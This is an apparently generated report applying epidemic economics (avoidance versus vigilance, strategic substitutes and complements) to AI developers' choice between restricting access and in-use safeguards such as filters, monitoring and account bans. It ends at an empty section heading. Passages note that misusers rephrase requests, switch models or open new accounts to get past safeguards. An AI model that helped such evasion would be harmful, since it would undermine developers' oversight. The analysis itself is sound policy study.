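# Restricting access to AI and safeguarding its use: substitutes or complements?

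## The two kinds of protection and the question about them

People can protect themselves from a contagious disease by staying at home, which reduces the number of occasions on which they could be infected, or by wearing a mask when they go out, which reduces the chance of infection on each occasion. In *Nash SIR*, a model of how people behave during an epidemic, the economist David McAdams (2020) calls cutting back on activity "avoidance" and taking more care during it "vigilance". Both terms apply well beyond disease. Avoidance means reducing the number of risky contacts or uses, and vigilance means reducing the chance of harm in each one that still takes place.

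Companies that develop AI systems face a similar choice. A capable system can help a misuser, a person who tries to use it to cause harm, and it can also give an ordinary user a wrong answer that does damage. A developer can respond with an access restriction, which controls who can use the system or whether the company releases it at all. It can also respond with an in-use safeguard, which is a control that acts while people use the system, such as a filter on its answers. Access restrictions correspond to avoidance, and in-use safeguards to vigilance. Users can likewise hand fewer tasks to an AI system or check its work more carefully.

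Most developers do some of both. It is much less clear how the two interact, particularly whether a company that vets its customers has more or less reason to filter their requests.

The comparison with disease has limits. A person who wears a mask bears much of the risk that the mask reduces, but much of the harm from AI misuse falls on outsiders, so a developer weighs that harm only as far as law, reputation or conscience gives it reason to. Misusers also look for another way in after meeting an obstacle, which a virus does not do.

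### Controls on access and controls on use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists most of the controls that developers now use. The main ones, with age checks added, sort as follows.

| Control | Kind | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld release | Access restriction | The developer keeps the model in-house, or runs it as a hosted service and keeps the underlying files private |
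| Staged release | Access restriction | The developer opens the model to progressively larger groups |
| Vetted-customer programme | Access restriction | The developer admits only customers who pass checks on who they are and what work they do |
| Age or identity check | Access restriction | The user proves age or identity before opening an account or a feature |
| Content filter | In-use safeguard | Software screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones |
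| Monitoring | In-use safeguard | The developer looks for signs of misuse, including signs that show only across many requests |
| Account ban | In-use safeguard | The developer cuts off a user after detecting misuse |
| User's own checking | In-use safeguard | The user reads, tests or verifies an answer before acting on it |

A model's trained refusals also count as in-use safeguards, because they take effect request by request. Removing dangerous material from the training data fits neither category, because it reduces what anyone can get out of the model, however closely the developer watches them.

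Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numerical parameters a model uses to turn a request into an answer. A developer who publishes them cannot recall them, can see little of what people do with them, and cannot stop a skilled user from removing the safeguards. Publishing weights therefore gives up most of the developer's control over both access and use, so nearly every question about trading one kind of control for the other concerns models that the developer still hosts.

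Two recent releases by the AI company Anthropic used these controls. In April 2026, it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, but added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests touching on cyberattacks, on biology and chemistry, or on attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic routes these requests to a weaker model. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that its staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

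Governments can restrict access too. Later that June, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Anthropic took Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 offline to comply with a presidential directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI restricted the release of its new model, Sol, at the president's request, and said it was combining "stronger safeguards and a phased release".

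The two kinds of protection are not always easy to separate. Bengio and colleagues list disabling accounts under access control, since it removes a user. But a developer can ban a user only after the user's conduct has given grounds for it, so for the question of how the two kinds of control interact, bans fit better with monitoring. Many access schemes also include in-use controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, would open the most capable tier only to organisations with a legitimate need, through hosted interfaces or access agreements "with identity, logging, and revocation". The identity check is an access restriction and the logging is an in-use safeguard, so assessing how such a scheme affects safety requires working out which part produced the effect.

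### Substitutes and complements

In economics, two protective measures are substitutes when more of one lowers the marginal benefit of the other (the gain from adding a little more of it), and complements when more of one raises that benefit.

Suppose a person has 20 meetings a week, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of infection. A mask that halves the chance cuts the weekly risk from about 20 in 1,000 to about 10. If the person first cuts back to 4 meetings, the mask cuts the risk from about 4 in 1,000 to about 2. The mask still halves the risk of each meeting, but it reduces the weekly risk by less because there are fewer meetings. On this count alone, staying at home and wearing a mask are substitutes.

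The two kinds of protection are complements when one raises the benefit of the other. Banning an AI account, which is an in-use safeguard, achieves little if the banned user can open a new account under another name five minutes later. An identity check at sign-up, which is an access restriction, makes the ban effective by preventing this.

To write the definition as a formula, let *a* stand for an actor's avoidance, *v* for the same actor's vigilance, and *U*(*a*, *v*) for the payoff, meaning everything the actor cares about, with benefits counted as positive and costs as negative. The sign of the cross derivative then decides the matter:

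∂²*U* / ∂*a* ∂*v* < 0 for substitutes, and ∂²*U* / ∂*a* ∂*v* > 0 for complements.

The derivative ∂*U*/∂*v* is the marginal benefit of vigilance, and differentiating it with respect to *a* gives the change in that benefit as avoidance rises. For any smooth payoff, the order of differentiation does not affect the result, so if vetting lowers the marginal benefit of filtering, filtering lowers the marginal benefit of vetting at the same rate.

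Counting infections is not enough to determine the sign, because *U* includes costs and pleasures as well as risks. Suppose a mask makes a meeting less enjoyable. A mask-wearer then gives up less by staying at home, which pushes the two measures towards being complements. Whether this effect outweighs the effect of having fewer meetings depends on the person and the disease.

Two measures can also be used together without being complements. In a bad flu season, people may both stay at home more and wear masks more because the danger has grown, even if the two measures are substitutes. Whether measures are substitutes or complements depends on how one affects the value of the other while the danger stays the same. A developer's decision to tighten every control on a more dangerous model therefore does not show which they are.

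The same idea applies between actors. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 article by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer about competing firms, introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements. Two firms' decisions to produce more are strategic substitutes if one firm's decision lowers its rival's gain from producing more, and strategic complements if it raises that gain. For protective measures, the test is whether one actor's increase in protection lowers or raises another actor's incentive to increase its own. The cross derivative is then of one actor's payoff, taken with respect to its own choice and then the other actor's.

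### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about access and safeguards often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a single actor who relies more on one measure relies less on the other. A person who stays at home more may bother less with a mask, and a developer who vets customers may filter them less. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems, raises this question. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes identity verification and know-your-customer checks, the kind that banks run on new clients, as ways to decide who gets the more advanced capabilities. The company's later *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT‑5.5 get standard safeguards, verified defenders meet fewer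 refusals, and a smaller group gets the most permissive variant, with stronger verification and account-level controls. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the approach as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

Anthropic arranges its products similarly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The product with wider access therefore has stronger filtering. Whether the two protections are substitutes depends on whether the developer would filter everyone more heavily if it could not vet anyone, and the product arrangement alone does not settle that.

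A different question is whether one actor's use of a measure gives others more or less reason to use the same measure. If my neighbours stay at home, do I have more reason to stay at home or less? If one AI company holds back a model, does a competitor gain a reason to hold back too, or a reason to release its own and win customers? Only the strategic senses of "substitutes" and "complements" apply here, and knowing how each company trades vetting against filtering does not answer the question.

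The remaining question is how a developer's measure and its users' behaviour affect each other. The developer chooses between vetting and filtering, while users choose how often to use a system, what to use it for, how far to check its answers and whether to switch to another. A user who knows that software screens every answer might read those answers less closely, or might trust the system enough to use it for riskier work. A misuser who meets a filter might give up, rephrase the request or switch to another model. Results about epidemics apply least directly to this question, because everyone in the epidemic case has the same options, whereas developers and users have different ones.

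### How one protection can erode another

The question matters mostly to regulators and others who can require or subsidise one of the measures. If the two are substitutes, a rule that compels developers to vet their customers reduces what they gain from good filters, and some will spend less on filters. Similarly, a subsidy for filters might encourage wider release. The rule or subsidy can still do good on balance, but less than its designers would estimate if they assumed nothing else changed. If the two are complements, requiring or subsidising one has the welcome side effect of increasing the other.

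This bears on defence-in-depth, a principle that AI developers commonly invoke. Bengio and colleagues describe it as building several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, others still hold, and they give the example of combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. Suppose that vetting keeps out 90 per cent of misusers and that filters stop 90 per cent of the harmful requests from those who get in. Then 1 per cent of attempts succeed, provided that the developer does not weaken one layer because it has the other. If it relies on the vetting and lets the filters slip until they stop only half of harmful requests, 5 per cent succeed. That is still fewer than the 10 per cent that the original filters alone would have let through, but five times as many as with both layers at full strength.

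A protection can lose some or all of its effect through risk compensation, which means taking more risk, or less care, because another measure has made the activity safer. The best-known argument about it concerns drivers and goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman's work on car-safety rules. Compensation can be partial, complete or worse than complete. Suppose a mask halves the risk of infection at each meeting. A person who puts one on and goes from 20 meetings a week to 30 is still safer than before. At 40 the safety benefit is gone, and beyond 40 the risk is higher than it was at 20 without the mask. The person may still be better off because of the extra meetings, but the people they might infect have gained nothing.

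Displacement means the movement of users or misusers from a restricted system to another one. How much it matters depends on which other systems are available. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, raised this point when Fable went offline. The Winnipeg Free Press reported that he had reviewed an analysis of research on the model and saw no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If that is right, a misuser shut out of Fable loses little. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related measure, marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Displacement can also increase harm if people leave a system with good filters and monitoring for a downloadable one that has neither.

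### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorist can use a mathematical model to derive the sign of the cross derivative from stated assumptions, and readers can see which assumption the sign depends on. This is very useful when there are intuitive arguments for either sign. But the math can't establish that the assumption holds for flu, or for a company selling access to a language model.

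Field studies measure what people did when something real was at stake. They are hard to interpret because cautious people tend to take many precautions at once. If a survey finds that mask-wearers also stay at home more, researchers can learn little from it about the effect of one habit on the other. They can learn more when a protection comes from outside, through a new law or a free supply, and they can compare people who got it with similar people who did not.

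The evidence on AI developers so far consists mainly of case reports: announcements, policy documents and news stories. These show which controls a company changed, in what order, and what reasons it gave. But only a handful of companies make these decisions, they choose what to publish, and they tend to introduce new controls at the same time as a more capable model. Nobody can observe what the same company would have done with the same model under a different access policy.

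Experiments deal with that problem by assigning people at random to different conditions. An experimenter might tell a random half of an AI tool's users that a filter has screened its answers, then count the errors each half catches. Any difference between the groups then has a clear cause. However, these experiments are less realistic, since the tasks are usually short and mistakes have little consequence for the participants. They are also far easier to run on users than on developers, because nobody can randomise developers' release decisions.

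## The epidemic game in which people choose both

McAdams made his remark about avoidance and vigilance at the end of *Nash SIR*, which is otherwise about avoidance alone. The reasons for it come mostly from how he models avoidance.

### How distancing works in *Nash SIR*

McAdams starts from the SIR model, which epidemiologists use to track how many people are susceptible to a disease, infected with it or recovered from it. He adds people who carry the virus without symptoms, so someone who has not yet been ill cannot tell whether they are still susceptible, infectious or already immune. People who fall ill isolate automatically, and people who have recovered from illness know they are immune and go about as usual. Only those who have not yet been ill choose, at each moment, how far to distance themselves. A person who distances as much as possible avoids a fraction α of meetings.

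People who distance give up some of their activities. McAdams sorts activities into three kinds. Isolated activities, such as lifting weights at home, go on as before. Public activities, such as taking a walk or buying petrol, require going out but not company. Social activities, such as seeing friends or working together in an office, are worth more when more people are available to join in. Most earlier economic models left out this dependence on other people's availability, so other people's distancing could only weaken a person's own reason to distance.

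Suppose that everyone else who has not yet been ill distances with intensity *d*, between 0 and 1. Let *b*₁ be the value of public activity and *b*₂ the value of social activity when everyone is available. Let *N* be the share of the population that has not yet been ill and *R* the share that has recovered from illness. Finally, let *L* be the loss that a person can expect from going out normally while everyone else does so too. It is the product of the transmission rate, the share of people carrying the virus, the person's chance of still being susceptible and the harm that an infection does. In this notation, McAdams's two formulas are:

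Marginal gain from distancing = α(1 − α*d*)*L*

Marginal cost of distancing = α[*b*₁ + *b*₂((1 − α*d*)*N* + *R*)]

As *d* rises and more people stay at home, a person gains less by staying at home too, because there are fewer carriers to run into. The person also gives up less, because there are fewer friends and colleagues to see. Other people's distancing discourages one's own if the gain falls faster than what the person gives up, and encourages it if the gain falls more slowly. The gain falls at the rate α²*L* and what the person gives up falls at the rate α²*b*₂*N*, so distancing decisions are strategic substitutes when *L* is greater than *b*₂*N* and strategic complements when it is smaller.

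In one case, full distancing avoids every meeting (α = 1), nobody has yet fallen ill (*N* = 1, *R* = 0), and *b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = 2 and *L* = 10. If nobody distances, the marginal gain of distancing is 10 and the marginal cost is 3, so people start to stay at home. If everyone distances completely, the gain is 0 and the cost is 1, so people start to go out. The gain and cost are both 1.25 when people avoid 87.5 per cent of their meetings. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing their choice while the others keep theirs.

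If *L* falls to 1.5, company matters more than infection. Distancing by others then strengthens each person's case for distancing, because it reduces the net loss from doing so from 1.5 to 1. But distancing is still a net loss, so each person does best by going out whatever the others do.

McAdams's Proposition 1 generalises this. At any moment of the epidemic, the distancing game has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Strategic complements don't produce two, one with everybody out and one with everybody at home, because whenever the game has complements, going out is the best choice regardless of what others do. The result applies only to a single moment. The harm of an infection depends on how people expect the rest of the epidemic to go, and McAdams finds that there can be several equilibrium paths over its whole course.

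### The remark about vigilance and where it came from

In his concluding remarks, McAdams suggests that future work let people choose their vigilance as well as their avoidance. He expects people's vigilance decisions always to be strategic substitutes, and their avoidance decisions to be either substitutes or complements. He also expects "more vigilance promoting less avoidance, and more avoidance promoting less vigilance". He offers no equations or proof for this. The successor paper, *Equilibrium Social Activity during an Epidemic* (McAdams, Song and Zou, 2022), still gives people only one choice, whether to be active, and treats masks as something that a government hands out.

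McAdams credits the idea of vigilance to Quercioli and Smith's *Contagious Matching Games*, which was written in 2006 but not posted online until 2020. Keppo, Quercioli and colleagues show how the idea developed in *The Behavioral SIR Model*, a set of slides for a talk in April 2020. A person who takes vigilance *v* lets through a fraction *f*(*v*) of the infections that would otherwise pass, and each extra unit of vigilance reduces that fraction by less than the one before. When that person meets someone who takes vigilance *w*, the transmission rate falls from β to β*f*(*v*)*f*(*w*). Each person chooses their vigilance to minimise the expected loss from infection plus the cost of vigilance.

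Keppo and colleagues use vigilance to represent both wearing a mask and not meeting people. In the second case, *f*(*v*) is the fraction of meetings that a person keeps. Because the model has only one choice variable, nobody in it can trade masks against staying at home. In a later version, also called *The Behavioral SIR Model*, Engle, Keppo and colleagues (2020) describe the behaviour as avoidance instead. They report that during the 2009 swine flu epidemic a 10 per cent rise in the number of infected people went with a rise of only 8 to 9 per cent in new infections. People protecting themselves more as the danger grew would produce the same pattern whether they wore masks or cancelled plans.

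Economists have often been content to model one choice because the distinction between staying at home and taking care hardly matters for counting infections. As McAdams (2020) explains in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, a review of the field, most models assume that a person who stays at home cancels the meetings they would have had. Under that assumption, half of all susceptible people staying at home prevents exactly as many infections as half of them taking perfect care. This equivalence fails if the people who still go out meet each other instead. The distinction does matter for what people give up, because a person who wears a mask to dinner can still have dinner with others, while a person who stays at home misses it.

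### A derivation with two choices

The short calculation below checks McAdams's remark. It is this report's own simplified working and does not come from his paper. It covers a single moment, holds the prevalence of the disease fixed and assumes everyone faces the same risks.

Let *a* and *v* be a person's own avoidance and vigilance, and *A* and *V* other people's, all between 0 and 1. Avoidance is the fraction of activity given up, and vigilance is the fraction of the remaining risk that a person's care removes. The payoff is

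*U* = (1 − *a*)(*b*₁ + *b*₂(1 − *A*)) − *L*(1 − *a*)(1 − *A*)(1 − *v*)(1 − *V*) − *k*(*v*)

The first term is the value of going out, which is greater when others are out too. The second is the expected loss from infection, which is smaller if either the person or the others stay at home or take care. The last, *k*(*v*), is the cost of care, which rises at an increasing rate with *v* and doesn't depend on how many people the person meets. If *v* and *V* are zero and taking no care has no cost, the game reduces to McAdams's distancing game for the case in which full distancing avoids every meeting and nobody has yet fallen ill.

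The cross derivatives of *U* are as follows.

| Own choice | Other choice | Cross derivative | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Own vigilance | −*L*(1 − *A*)(1 − *V*) | Negative |
| Vigilance | Others' vigilance | −*L*(1 − *a*)(1 − *A*) | Negative |
| Vigilance | Others' avoidance | −*L*(1 − *a*)(1 − *V*) | Negative |
| Avoidance | Others' vigilance | −*L*(1 − *A*)(1 − *v*) | Negative |
| Avoidance | Others' avoidance | *b*₂ − *L*(1 − *v*)(1 − *V*) | Either |

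(The negative entries become zero in extreme cases, such as when everyone else stays at home completely.)

These signs agree with McAdams's remark. Each of a person's measures leaves less risk for the other to remove, as in the example of 20 meetings a week. Other people's precautions also leave less risk for that person's measures to remove.

Only other people's avoidance can push a person's own avoidance in either direction, because it reduces the pleasure of going out as well as the danger. It encourages staying at home if *b*₂ is greater than *L*(1 − *v*)(1 − *V*), meaning that the company at a meeting is worth more than the infection risk that remains after both sides have taken care. But look at the marginal benefit of avoidance:

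∂*U*/∂*a* = −*b*₁ − (1 − *A*)[*b*₂ − *L*(1 − *v*)(1 − *V*)]

When the term in square brackets is positive, the whole expression is negative, and other people's avoidance can raise it to at most −*b*₁. So, whatever level of care a person has chosen, they do not want to avoid anything in the range where others' avoidance would encourage their own. This is the same logic as in Proposition 1, with care making *L* effectively smaller. With *L* = 10 and *b*₂ = 2, the bracket turns positive once everyone's care removes more than about 55 per cent of the risk.

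This conclusion depends heavily on who spreads the disease, because in the formula the people who provide company also bring the risk of infection. *The Political Economy of Epidemic Management* (McAdams and Day, 2024) uses the same values *b*₁ and *b*₂ but lets people transmit the disease before they have symptoms, after symptoms appear, or both. It assumes that people weigh only current risks and benefits. Its Proposition 3 covers diseases that only visibly sick people transmit, which was roughly true of SARS in 2003. When more healthy people go out, they then add company without adding risk, so the game always has strategic complements, and people may really stay at home.

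For example, suppose that sick people impose an expected loss of 2 on anyone who goes out, whoever else is out, and keep *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 2. If everyone healthy goes out, each gets 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. A person who goes out alone gets 1 − 2 = −1. Everyone going out and everyone staying at home are therefore both equilibria, although everyone prefers the first. For diseases like this, the claim that nobody wants to stay at home anyway is wrong. But a person's own avoidance and vigilance are still substitutes, because a mask makes each outing safer.

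The claim that vigilance decisions are always strategic substitutes also depends on multiplying (1 − *v*) by (1 − *V*), a form that Keppo and colleagues say they chose for simplicity. Hedlund, Hernández-Chanto and Oyarzún (2021), in *Contagion Management through Information Disclosure*, allow a more general relation between two people's efforts and the chance of infection, and find that the efforts can be substitutes or complements. For example, if a precaution works only when both people take it, the chance of infection is 1 − *vV* instead of (1 − *v*)(1 − *V*), and one person's care becomes more valuable as the other takes more. In their model, when the complementarity is strong, people can jump from no effort to full effort as the risk grows. Masks that each block part of the virus fit the multiplicative form reasonably well, but a precaution that needs cooperation may not.

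### A worked example

Suppose again that *b*₁ = 1, *b*₂ = 2 and *L* = 10, and let the cost of care be *k*(*v*) = 2.5*v*². If care is impossible, people avoid 87.5 per cent of their activity, as before. The remaining eighth is worth 0.125 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.156 to each person, and the expected loss from infection is 10 × 0.125² = 0.156. The payoff is exactly zero because people who are willing to divide their time between going out and staying at home must find the two equally good, and staying at home completely gives a payoff of zero.

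Once care is possible, everyone goes out. Each person raises their care until the marginal benefit, 10(1 − *V*), equals the marginal cost, 5*v*. If everyone does the same, 10(1 − *v*) = 5*v*, so each removes two thirds of the risk. The expected infection loss is 10 × (1/3)² = 1.11, and the cost of care is 2.5 × (2/3)² = 1.11. Going out with everyone else is worth 3, so the payoff is 0.78. Staying at home still yields zero, so nobody gains by switching to it. This is the only equilibrium at these numbers, because going out with the best level of care beats staying at home however many others are out.

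Infections therefore rise about sevenfold, but people are better off. Each contact is only a ninth as dangerous as before, because both sides have cut the risk to a third. But there are 64 times as many contacts, because both sides go out eight times as much. This risk compensation more than cancels the safety benefit. A health department that counted only infections would conclude that masks had done harm, because it would overlook the 87.5 per cent of ordinary life that people had regained.

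The gain in welfare, however, depends on the cost of care being low enough for everyone to go out. The table gives the equilibria for three costs of care, with the infection loss averaged over the whole population.

| Cost of care | Avoidance | Risk removed by each person who goes out | Infection loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care impossible | 87.5% | None | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2.5*v*² | 0% | 67% | 1.11 | 0.78 |
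| 3*v*², most people at home | 75% | 29% | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3*v*², everyone out | 0% | 62.5% | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 5*v*² | 83% | 14% | 0.21 | 0 |

If care costs twice as much as in the first example (5*v*²), most people still stay at home. Infections are about a third higher than without any care, and nobody is better off. McAdams and colleagues proved a similar result for an epidemic that unfolds over time, in a model where people never recover from infection. If the benefits of activity do not depend on company, and the disease is severe, the epidemic settles into a steady state in which people have the same expected lifetime welfare as if they were never allowed to go out. If the disease is severe enough, a policy that modestly lowers transmission, such as free masks, leaves more people infected in the new steady state and does not change lifetime welfare. When company does matter, such a policy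 can raise long-run welfare, provided that the epidemic keeps oscillating.

People in the example also sort themselves into two groups. Care costs the same however often a person uses it, so it most benefits someone who goes out a lot. Each person does best by either going out fully and taking care, or staying at home and taking none. At a cost of 5*v*², about 17 per cent of people go out and the rest stay in, even though they all started with the same preferences.

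At the intermediate cost, 3*v*², there are two stable equilibria, one with three quarters of people at home and one with everybody out. McAdams's Proposition 1 rules this out when people choose only avoidance. Each person who goes out adds risk but also company, and people who are out take more care as the crowd grows. Past a certain point, the company and extra care outweigh the added risk, so each person who goes out makes going out more attractive to the next. McAdams warns in his review that the effects of a change can be unintuitive in games with strategic substitutes, especially when people choose more than one thing. The cross derivatives describe changes in one choice at a time, whereas here avoidance and vigilance change together.

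All these figures are for a fixed prevalence, but a sevenfold rise in infections would soon change it. If prevalence doubled, *L* would rise from 10 to 20. Everyone going out would still be an equilibrium, but each person would remove 80 per cent of the risk, and the infection loss would fall from 1.11 to 0.80. Care would therefore slow the epidemic as it grew. The same review works through a simple case in which people can remove all risk by accepting a loss of *c* per unit of time, and they see an infection as doing harm *H*. They start taking care when the infected share of the population reaches *c*/(β*H*). From then on, just enough of them take care to keep the share at that level, until enough people are immune for the epidemic to decline without precautions.

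### Paying once or paying at every contact

The result that avoidance lowers vigilance depends on whether the cost of vigilance varies with the number of contacts. In the formula so far, the cost *k*(*v*) does not. This assumption fits a vaccination, or an expensive respirator that lasts for months. It fits disposable masks much less well, and it does not fit the discomfort of talking through a mask, which recurs in every conversation.

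Suppose instead that people pay for care at each contact. A person has (1 − *a*)(1 − *A*) contacts, so the total cost of care becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *A*)*k*(*v*). The marginal benefit of vigilance is still proportional to the number of contacts, but now so is its marginal cost. The number of contacts cancels out, and the person chooses *v* so that

*k*′(*v*) = *L*(1 − *V*)

where *k*′(*v*) is the cost of a little more care at one contact. Neither *a* nor *A* appears. Someone who cuts their outings from ten a week to two has fewer occasions to wear a mask but exactly the same reason to wear one on each. At a given prevalence, then, avoidance no longer lowers vigilance. If enough people stay at home for prevalence to fall, *L* falls too and people take less care, but that happens through the state of the epidemic and takes time.

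Vigilance still lowers avoidance, but the effect now runs only in that direction. Without care, each contact carries an expected loss of *L*(1 − *V*). With care, the person instead bears *L*(1 − *v*)(1 − *V*) + *k*(*v*), which is smaller whenever care is worth taking. People therefore have less reason to cancel contacts.

This is consistent with the rule that cross derivatives are the same in both directions. The cross derivative is now −(1 − *A*)[*L*(1 − *V*) − *k*′(*v*)], which is zero at the level of care the person chooses, so a very small change in either measure from that point has no effect on the case for the other. At lower levels of care the derivative is negative, because more care would still be worthwhile. The one-way effect therefore comes from larger changes, as when masks first become available or suddenly get cheaper.

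The results can depend heavily on whether the cost of care is fixed or arises at each contact. At 2.5*v*² it makes no difference, because everyone goes out anyway. At 5*v*², people with a fixed cost stay at home 83 per cent of the time on average, and those who go out remove only 14 per cent of the risk. People with a per-contact cost remove half the risk however often they go out, and they avoid only 43 per cent of their activity. Their infection loss is 0.82, about four times as high as with a fixed cost, and the payoff is zero in both cases. Many real protections combine the two kinds of cost, as an AI developer's filters and human reviewers do. For these, avoidance should still lower vigilance, but by less than if the whole cost were fixed.

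Cerdeiro (2015), in *Contagion Exposure and Protection Technology*, studied a closely related distinction and found a stronger effect. In his model, people choose how much to spend on protection but not how many contacts they have, and they can catch the disease again after recovering. Protection expires with some probability in each period. At one extreme it lasts for a single interaction, like hand sanitiser or a mask, and at the other it never expires, like a vaccine that works against every mutation.

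Cerdeiro proved that the pattern reverses at a threshold of durability. If protection is durable and effective enough, people with many contacts have the strongest reason to buy it, because they use it most. This agrees with the formula in which people pay once. If protection wears off quickly, people with few contacts have the strongest reason to buy it. They meet others so rarely that they can expect to stay healthy for a long time after one payment, whereas people with very many contacts would have to pay constantly and may give up on protecting themselves.

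He compares people with different numbers of contacts rather than following one person who cuts back. But if the same incentives apply to that person, going out less would make them more willing to pay for a mask for each outing, which is the opposite of what McAdams expected.

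## Epidemic models that change the answer

The two-choice game assumes that a cancelled meeting isn't replaced. That is reasonable for a walk in the park, but not for finding a sexual partner or enough players for basketball. In those cases, people will usually find somebody else if the first person stays at home, so it matters who stays at home and who is still looking.

### When cautious people leave the pool

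In *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, Kremer (1996) lets people choose how many partners to have and then matches them at random, so that everyone gets the number they chose. McAdams illustrates the consequence with a population divided equally into high-activity and low-activity people. If everyone were fully active, each person would meet 6 people of each type per period. The low-activity people then halve their activity.

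| | Usual model: cancelled meetings disappear | Kremer's model: people find someone else |
|---|---|---|
| A high-activity person meets | 6 high, 3 low | 8 high, 4 low |
| A low-activity person meets | 3 high, 1.5 low | 4 high, 2 low |

In the usual model, a high-activity person with 12 partners loses 3 low-activity ones and keeps the rest. In Kremer's, the same person still has 12 partners, but 8 of them are now high-activity, up from 6. If 30 per cent of high-activity people and no low-activity people carry the virus, the person's average number of infected partners stays at 1.8 in the usual model but rises to 2.4 in Kremer's.

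When cautious people withdraw, those who remain therefore have more reason to withdraw too. In the two-choice game, other people's avoidance could encourage one's own only by making company scarcer, and in that range nobody wanted to stay at home. Here, avoidance encourages more avoidance by raising the danger for those who remain, so people may well act on it. Kremer finds that this feedback can produce several steady states, and that early public health efforts may help a society reach one of the better ones. A riskier pool also gives people more reason to use condoms, so other people's avoidance can encourage vigilance as well.

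All this requires the people who leave to be safer than those who stay. If infected people withdraw, the pool improves. (Misusers who move from one AI system to another likewise change the mix of users on both.)

Kremer also argues that greater risk can make highly active people fatalistic, so that they barely cut back or even become more active. Someone who will probably catch the virus anyway adds little to their risk by taking another partner. Suppose the chance of infection from each partner rises from 5 to 10 per cent. For someone with 2 partners, the risk added by a third rises from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points, but for someone with 40, the risk added by one more falls from 0.6 to 0.15 points.

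The same arithmetic can make a person's own avoidance and vigilance complements. Suppose condoms halve the risk per partner from 10 to 5 per cent. For a person with 40 partners, they lower the total chance of infection by only 11 points, from 98 to 87 per cent. If the person first cuts back to 10 partners, condoms lower it by 25 points, from 65 to 40 per cent. With further cuts the two measures become substitutes again, and at 5 partners condoms lower the chance by 18 points. The two-choice game doesn't show this pattern because expected harm in it is proportional to the number of contacts, which is accurate only when the total risk is small.

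An earlier working paper, *Can Having Fewer Partners Increase Prevalence of Aids?*, made preliminary calculations from survey data on sexual activity. They suggested that most people had so few partners that further reductions would, through the matching effect, raise the long-run prevalence of HIV. If that holds up, public health messages should stress condoms over abstinence, because cautious people who use condoms stay in the pool of partners and make it safer for others, instead of leaving it to riskier people.

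### Why similar people divide into two groups

*Interaction, Protection and Epidemics* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) uses Kremer's way of matching people but lets them choose protection as well as contacts. Everyone has the same preferences and can live for two periods. Protection works perfectly and costs the same however many contacts a person has. An unprotected person may catch the disease from a contact or, with a small probability, from another source. Anyone who catches it in the first period dies before the second.

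The following numbers are for illustration and do not come from their paper. Let *k* contacts be worth 1 − (1 − *k*/10)² in each period, so that ten contacts are worth 1 and eight are worth 0.96. Protection costs 0.41. An infected contact passes on the disease 20 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of unprotected people catch it from another source. In equilibrium, 38 per cent of people buy protection, and an unprotected person with eight contacts has a 37 per cent chance of infection. Each person then has four main options:

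| | Ten contacts | Eight contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 1 + 1 − 0.41 = **1.59** | 0.96 + 1 − 0.41 = 1.55 |
| Unprotected | 1 + 0.55 = 1.55 | 0.96 + 0.63 = **1.59** |

Each person does best by buying either full protection or none, as in the two-choice game with a fixed cost of care. As more people buy protection, infections fall and going without becomes more attractive, until the two options are equally good.

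Because the two measures are substitutes for each person, the people with the most contacts are the best protected. This also reverses Kremer's effect on the pool. Here, the people who cut back on contacts are the unprotected ones, so the pool becomes safer when they withdraw.

Goyal and Vigier also compare this outcome with one in which people cannot change their number of contacts. In the example, 54 per cent of people then buy protection and 19 per cent of the population catches the disease. When people can reduce their contacts, only 38 per cent buy protection and 23 per cent catch the disease. Goyal and Vigier prove that letting people reduce their contacts leads fewer to buy protection and more to catch the disease whenever some people, but not all, buy protection in both cases. Those who give up protection reduce their contacts, but not by enough to make up for it.

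The model's most surprising result is that a more contagious disease can infect fewer people. While a disease is mildly contagious, nobody buys protection, and people respond to a rise in contagiousness by seeing fewer people. Above a threshold, further rises lead more people to buy protection, while the unprotected keep the same number of contacts. In the example, doubling the chance of transmission to 40 per cent raises the protected share from 38 to 67 per cent and lowers the infected share from 23 to 12 per cent.

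Giving a few people free protection may achieve nothing, because others stop buying it until buying it and going without are equally good again. Goyal and Vigier therefore suggest targeting the people who value contact least, since they are the least likely to have bought protection themselves. The main results also hold if the cost of protection rises with the number of contacts instead of being fixed, provided that people decide in advance to protect themselves at every contact or at none.

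### Paying for distance or paying for vaccination

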